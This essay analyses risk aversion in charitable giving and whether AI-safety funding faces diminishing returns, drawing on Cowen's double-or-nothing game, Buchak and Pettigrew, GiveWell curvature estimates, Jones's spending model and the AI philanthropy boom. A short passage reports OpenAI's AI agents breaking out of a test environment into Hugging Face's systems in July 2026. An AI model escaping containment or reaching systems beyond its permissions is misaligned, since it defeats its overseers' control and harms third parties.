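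Bankman-Fried was firmer about good itself. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wanted to be sure the second Earth would double the value, but he didn't reject the game. When Cowen said that repeated play would end in nonexistence, he replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

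Each round of Cowen's game raises the expected value by 2%. After ten rounds, there is about a 1 in 840 chance that there are 1,024 Earths, and otherwise nothing is left, so all the expected value comes from that unlikely case.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the entire staff of its charitable arm, the Future Fund, resigned (80,000 Hours, 2022). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The fraud is a separate matter from the theory of risk, because taking customers' money for bets they had not agreed to would have been wrong however favourable the odds. Trammell suspects that confused thinking about philanthropy and risk partly explains Bankman-Fried's willingness to gamble, which is plausible but hard to test.

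Wiblin's response later in 2022 addressed the theory. He had introduced the interview by saying that a donor should prefer a 10% chance of $15 billion to a certain $1 billion. The journalist Matthew Yglesias criticised this, and Wiblin agreed that at that scale returns fall too quickly to ignore. In the small fields that Bankman-Fried cared about most, an extra $15 billion would make total funding two to five times as large, and the last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first. Wiblin now leaned towards the certain $1 billion, but would still take a 10% chance of $15 million over a certain $1 million. He also pointed out that a foundation that loses its endowment leaves other people's organisations stranded, which can be worse than never having funded them.

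Wiblin's multiples imply that the other donors in those fields had between about $4 billion and $15 billion. If their money is safe, the gamble does more expected good when that total is above about $4 billion on the square-root curve, or above about $11.5 billion on the logarithmic curve. Donors could therefore reasonably disagree about this bet, and one commenter told Wiblin he should probably have kept his original answer.

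### Caution about good itself

Diminishing returns to money can't justify refusing Cowen's game, because its prizes are already measured in amounts of good. Refusing it on principle requires *moral* risk aversion, which means accepting less expected good in exchange for a lower chance of a very bad or useless result.

*How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak, 2023) applies to charity a theory of choice that permits caution about risk. The theory values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding a weighted value for each possible improvement. A cautious person may give an improvement less weight than its probability. For instance, she might square the probability, so that an even chance gets a weight of ¼.

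In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species. One nature reserve guarantees her 49 new species, and another offers an even chance of 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49. But if she squares the probability of seeing the 100 species, the second reserve is worth only 25 to her, so she goes to the first. Diminishing utility can't be the reason, because her hundredth species is worth as much to her as her first.

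A sceptic may suspect that 100 species are not worth twice as much to her as 50. Defenders of the theory reply with a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each, so maximising expected utility can't produce both choices, whatever utilities people assign to the sums of money. It can if the utilities also include the regret of having passed up a sure million, so the pattern is some evidence for the theory but doesn't prove it.

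Moral risk aversion changes how people should give. Suppose two charities each have an independent, even chance of doing 1 or 2 units of good per $100. A gift of $200 does 3 units of expected good however the donor divides it. A donor who squares probabilities would value the gift at 2.5 units if one charity gets everything and about 2.63 if the two split it equally. Buchak also compares three projects with equal expected good. A cautious donor would rank first the project that makes a catastrophe less likely, then the one that brings a small, certain improvement, and last the one that slightly raises the chance of something wonderful.

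That ranking may not favour preventing human extinction. Pettigrew argues that extinction may not be the worst outcome, and that preventing it makes every long future more likely, including miserable ones. His model gives a billion years of great happiness a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a billion years of equally intense misery 1 in 10 million. The happy future is 100 times as likely, so preventing extinction has the higher expected utility.

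Now suppose the person choosing is mildly risk-averse and raises probabilities to the power 1.5, so that an even chance of 100 birds is worth as much as 35 for certain. The weight on the happy future falls to about 3 in 100 million, and the weight on the miserable one rises to 15 in 100 million. With these weights, doing nothing is better than preventing extinction but worse than hastening it.

Pettigrew doesn't endorse this conclusion. He expects many readers to think it refutes the moral assumptions behind it, such as measuring good by pleasure minus pain, but he remains agnostic. The conclusion could equally count against the theory of risk. It also depends on invented probabilities. If the miserable future is a tenth as likely as he supposes, the same person should prevent extinction.

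Pettigrew extends the argument to donors who aren't cautious themselves. In his example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous section, where the leader's fall would injure them all. Five would go on and three would turn back, and he thinks the leader should turn back. If people whose choices may harm others should give extra weight to the cautious among them, a risk-neutral donor may have to act cautiously too. Buchak (2026) similarly connects taking risks for another person with how to distribute benefits and burdens across people.

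Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, takes the opposite view, that people may be cautious about their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. There is a good argument for this in some cases. Suppose one treatment will certainly save 49 of 100 patients, though nobody knows which, and another has an even chance of saving all or none. Each patient has a 49% chance of surviving with the first treatment and a 50% chance with the second. Even a very cautious patient who wanted to live would choose the second, so a donor who funds the first out of caution goes against what all 100 patients would choose for themselves.

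Donors who make many grants have another reason to be neutral about risk. Over hundreds of small, independent grants, good and bad luck mostly cancel, so choosing the highest expected value each time will almost certainly do more good overall. This doesn't apply to Cowen's game, where the player stakes all earlier winnings in every round.

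## Does money for AI safety face diminishing returns?

Wiblin changed his answer about the $15 billion gamble because he thought small fields run short of good uses for money. Global health is the easiest field in which to estimate how soon this happens, because charities there deliver the same few products to millions of people at known prices.

GiveWell researches which charities do the most good per dollar. In 2021, Alexander Berger and Peter Favaloro of the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) estimated the curvature η for GiveWell's charities at 0.375. They fitted a curve to GiveWell's projections, about which they were quite uncertain. On that curve, doubling the budget makes the last dollar worth 23% less. Increasing the budget tenfold leaves the last dollar worth about 42% of its original value, compared with 10% under logarithmic returns.

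In 2020, Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for donors, had made a rough estimate that the curvature was at least 1 and perhaps more than 3. His estimate was for investment risk, where governments and poor families have more to spend at the same time as donors, as in Trammell's malaria example. Berger and Favaloro's figure applies when only GiveWell's donors spend more, so it is more useful for deciding how much to give to these charities.

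GiveWell's expansion in 2026 is a rough test of the lower figure. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in GiveWell grants for 2025 and forecasts about $1 billion or more for 2026. On Berger and Favaloro's curve, that increase should make the last dollar worth about 28% less. GiveWell has lowered the standard a grant must meet from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, a 25% drop. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because GiveWell may lower the standard again and keeps finding new programmes.

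The extra money comes mostly from Coefficient Giving, which raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the foundation expects other donors to give much more later, so it wants to spend while good opportunities are still cheap. The foundation also halved its standard, so each dollar it grants now has to do as much good as giving $1,000, rather than $2,000, to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Halving the standard makes room for about six times as much spending where η is 0.375, but only twice as much where returns are logarithmic, which is why a foundation with more to spend sends so much of it to bed nets and vaccines.

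The Economist reported in August 2026 that the cost of saving one more child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more. Funding would have to rise about 19-fold before the cost tripled on Berger and Favaloro's curve, and threefold on a logarithmic one. Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, considers the higher cost good news, because the price rises only after donors have paid for the cheaper ways of saving children.

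### Research has no price list

No comparable public estimate seems to exist for AI safety. Trammell reported that Open Philanthropy's staff were working on estimates for other fields but considered much of the work too preliminary to publish. Berger and Favaloro guessed that research and advocacy have roughly logarithmic returns, because they depend more on skilled people than on goods a charity can simply buy.

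The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt made a theoretical case for logarithmic returns to research in 2014. Suppose a funder has 40 open problems and doesn't know how hard any of them is. Ten will cost between $100,000 and $1 million to solve, ten between $1 million and $10 million, and so on up to $1 billion. Spending up to $1 million on each problem solves ten, up to $10 million solves twenty, and up to $100 million solves thirty. Each tenfold increase solves ten more problems, so the returns are logarithmic.

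Trammell objects that this assumes its conclusion. The returns are logarithmic only because the example puts the same number of problems in each tenfold range of cost. If the costs were spread evenly on a square-root scale, the returns would follow a square root and η would be ½. Even if the number of solved problems rose logarithmically, their total benefit might not. The last ten solutions could complete a method that is useless without them, or they could solve problems that nobody needs solved.

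In Trammell's more concrete model, each unit of money buys another safeguard against a catastrophe. The safeguards fail independently, and the catastrophe happens only if they all fail. The table assumes that each fails with probability 0.8 and that catastrophe is certain without them.

| Safeguards | Risk left | Cut made by the last one | Curvature η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20 points | 0.22 |
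| 2 | 64% | 16 points | 0.45 |
| 3 | 51.2% | 12.8 points | 0.67 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 8.2 points | 1.12 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 2.7 points | 2.23 |

Curvature here is the number of safeguards times 0.223, which is −log(0.8). It starts near zero and passes 1 between the fourth and fifth safeguards. So if AI safety resembles this model, returns are nearly constant while the field has little funding, and fall faster than under logarithmic utility once it has a lot. The initial level of risk doesn't affect the curvature. If the risk without safeguards is 10% instead of 100%, each safeguard reduces it by a tenth as much, but each reduction is still 80% of the one before.

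But the safeguards may not fail independently. Two monitoring systems built on the same AI model may both fail to detect the same trick, and then the second one cuts the risk by less than 16 points.

Returns increase rather than diminish when most of the benefit comes only after work passes a threshold. Suppose thieves can try to steal an AI company's model by three independent routes, each of which works with probability 0.8 unless the company closes it. Closing one route reduces the chance of theft by 3.2 percentage points, from 99.2% to 96%. Closing a second reduces it by 16 points, to 80%, and closing the third reduces it by 80 points, to zero. AI safety probably includes both work with diminishing returns and work with increasing returns, and nobody knows in what proportions.

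### Is the field far short of money?

The largest estimates of what the world should spend come from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses a curve with the same shape as the safeguards model:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ(x) is the risk of extinction after spending x, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of δ₀ that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. In the main case, the risk with no spending is 1% over the next ten years, and spending can remove half of it. Spending a year's national output would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones values an American life at $10 million, as US agencies do, and gives no weight to future generations.

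With these assumptions, Jones calculates that the United States should spend 15.8% of its output every year for the decade. The figure falls to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if the welfare of one future generation also counts. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random. The best share of output to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or the money did little to reduce it. According to Gilson (2026), 1% of American output is more than $310 billion a year.

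Jones's percentages appear to be too high by his own valuation of life. In the main case, each American would give up about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over the decade, to reduce the chance of dying from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. One unit in the model is ten years' income, so a life worth 180 years of consumption should count as 18 units, but the model uses 180. With that corrected, the first dollar in the main case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. At a 5% risk, the first dollar would buy about two dollars' worth, so some spending would be worthwhile. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

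Donors could learn little about diminishing returns at their scale from even a corrected model. If it takes about $31 trillion to halve the removable risk, $1 billion removes roughly one part in 45,000 of it, and the second billion removes almost exactly as much as the first. Someone who thinks a well-chosen billion would remove far more risk than that has a stronger case for funding than Jones's, but needs other evidence to support it.

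*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) compared Jones's figures with an estimate that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) A commenter replied that GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life that Jones's argument would justify spending. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but thought Jones was writing for governments, which use the $10 million figure in their decisions. The objection is a good one for donors, who can choose between AI safety and those charities.

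Coefficient Giving makes a more modest case in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It says it can typically find grants for outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI-safety grant of its main funder, Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

This is partly because Good Ventures declines some promising grants, such as those to certain conservative policy groups. Policy groups also benefit from donors who share their politics or nationality. Some grantees won't take most of their money from one source, so a dollar from someone else can let Good Ventures give another dollar. The foundation adds that independent donors can correct its mistakes, and that the whole field is short of money.

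The last of these reasons concerns the total amount of money, but the others concern who gives it, so the advantage should shrink as more independent donors arrive. Coefficient Giving published no calculation behind the multiple, and it was recruiting donors at the time.

### What money can't buy quickly

Funding has grown fast since then. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports AI-safety commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with the 2026 total on course to exceed $1 billion. Its 2024 commitments alone exceed the world total that Impatient_Longtermist used. The foundation had also estimated that climate philanthropy was about 20 times as large as AI-safety philanthropy, which implies a total of $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. These totals evidently count different things.

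If returns were logarithmic and nothing else had changed since 2024, a sixfold budget would have made the foundation's last dollar worth a sixth as much. But AI systems are now far more capable, which gives safety researchers more to study and better tools, and more people want to do the work. These changes have probably raised the value of an extra dollar at every level of spending, so the growth in spending doesn't show how quickly returns diminish.

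Coefficient Giving says its main limit is staff time, and there are more promising projects than people to work on them. This is a case of diminishing returns, with skilled people as the fixed input. If the number of capable researchers and grantmakers can't grow this year, most of any extra money will go unspent until later.

A recruitment post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that each new hire would direct more than $30 million, and possibly more than $100 million, in the first year. Without the hire, the money would usually sit unspent for another year.

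The blogger Scott Alexander doubted this in the comments. He named five organisations he thought could each use another $10 million, and said that another funder hires temporary grantmakers who give away millions after a month or two of investigation. The grantmaker replied that some groups want money from other donors, that others wouldn't use more money well enough to meet the foundation's standard, and that staff don't have time to reassess everyone every few months. The post's author also wanted new staff mainly to design missing organisations and recruit founders for them, which takes more time per dollar than judging applications.

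The shortage of grantmakers therefore seems real, but it limits a large foundation more than a donor with $50,000 who already knows a good group. Over time, money can also ease the shortage by funding training and higher salaries. Coefficient Giving is encouraging its grantees to spend more on pay and computing power, and recently committed $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Coefficient Giving argues that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

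Donors may also fund safety work that AI companies would have paid for anyway. Suppose a company is ready to spend $10 million on stopping its models from obeying harmful requests, because lawsuits and bad publicity would cost it more. A donor who funds the same work saves the company $10 million, which it may then spend on making its models more capable. This problem is separate from diminishing returns, because even the donor's first dollar adds no safety work.

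AI companies have had stronger incentives to fund safety work since July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Donors concerned about displacing company money have reason to prefer work the companies are unlikely to fund, such as policy advocacy, ways of verifying a treaty, or research that will be useful only with much more advanced systems.

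Outside scrutiny is probably another example. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, to help investigate the Hugging Face breach. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger says such organisations clearly would not exist without philanthropy. The displacement argument seems strongest for work that makes today's products safer to sell.

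### Fortunes made from AI

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company was valued at $1.5 trillion and has pledged 5% of its shares, and that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. The company's pledge would be worth $75 billion at that valuation.

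Not all of this money is for AI safety. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic intends to keep much of its safety research inside the company and use the fund for other giving, possibly including help for workers affected by AI. The foundation that controls OpenAI also has a 26% stake in it, worth about $130 billion in October.

In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy. A tenth of that would be $37 billion a year, which Berger rounds to about $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes the money as enough for 100 GiveWells and arriving faster than anyone can absorb it.

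Nobody knows how much of the new money will reach AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) treats the new money for global health and wellbeing as the product of three uncertain numbers: what the shares are worth, what part of them goes to charity soon, and what part of that goes to the cause. The amount for AI safety depends on the same three numbers. If AI safety received a tenth of $37 billion on top of the present $1 billion or so, its budget would be almost five times as large. The last dollar would then do about 21% as much good as it does now under logarithmic returns, or 56% with the curvature that Berger and Favaloro found for global health.

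This money also carries correlated risk, because the donors' fortunes depend on the same few companies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI shares fall, the budget for investigating AI companies will shrink just as the case for investigating them grows stronger. That would be true if a serious accident caused the fall, but if shares fell because AI had stopped improving, the need for safety work might fall too.

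Some donors see this link as a reason to hold AI shares. The shares should be worth most when AI advances fastest, which may be when safety money does the most good. Trammell calls this *mission hedging* but doubts that it clearly favors holding AI shares, because their prices might instead be highest when AI is well under control and safety money matters less.

Suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly, and returns to safety spending are logarithmic. The field can hold either $2 billion in bonds or shares that will be worth $3 billion if AI advances fast and $1 billion if it advances slowly. Hedging with the shares is the better choice only if a given budget does at least 1.7 times as much good when AI advances fast as when it advances slowly.

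A small donor faces a stricter test if the rest of the field already holds AI shares. The field will then have three times as much money if AI advances fast, so each further dollar will do less good. The donor should buy AI shares too only if a given budget does more than three times as much good when AI advances fast.
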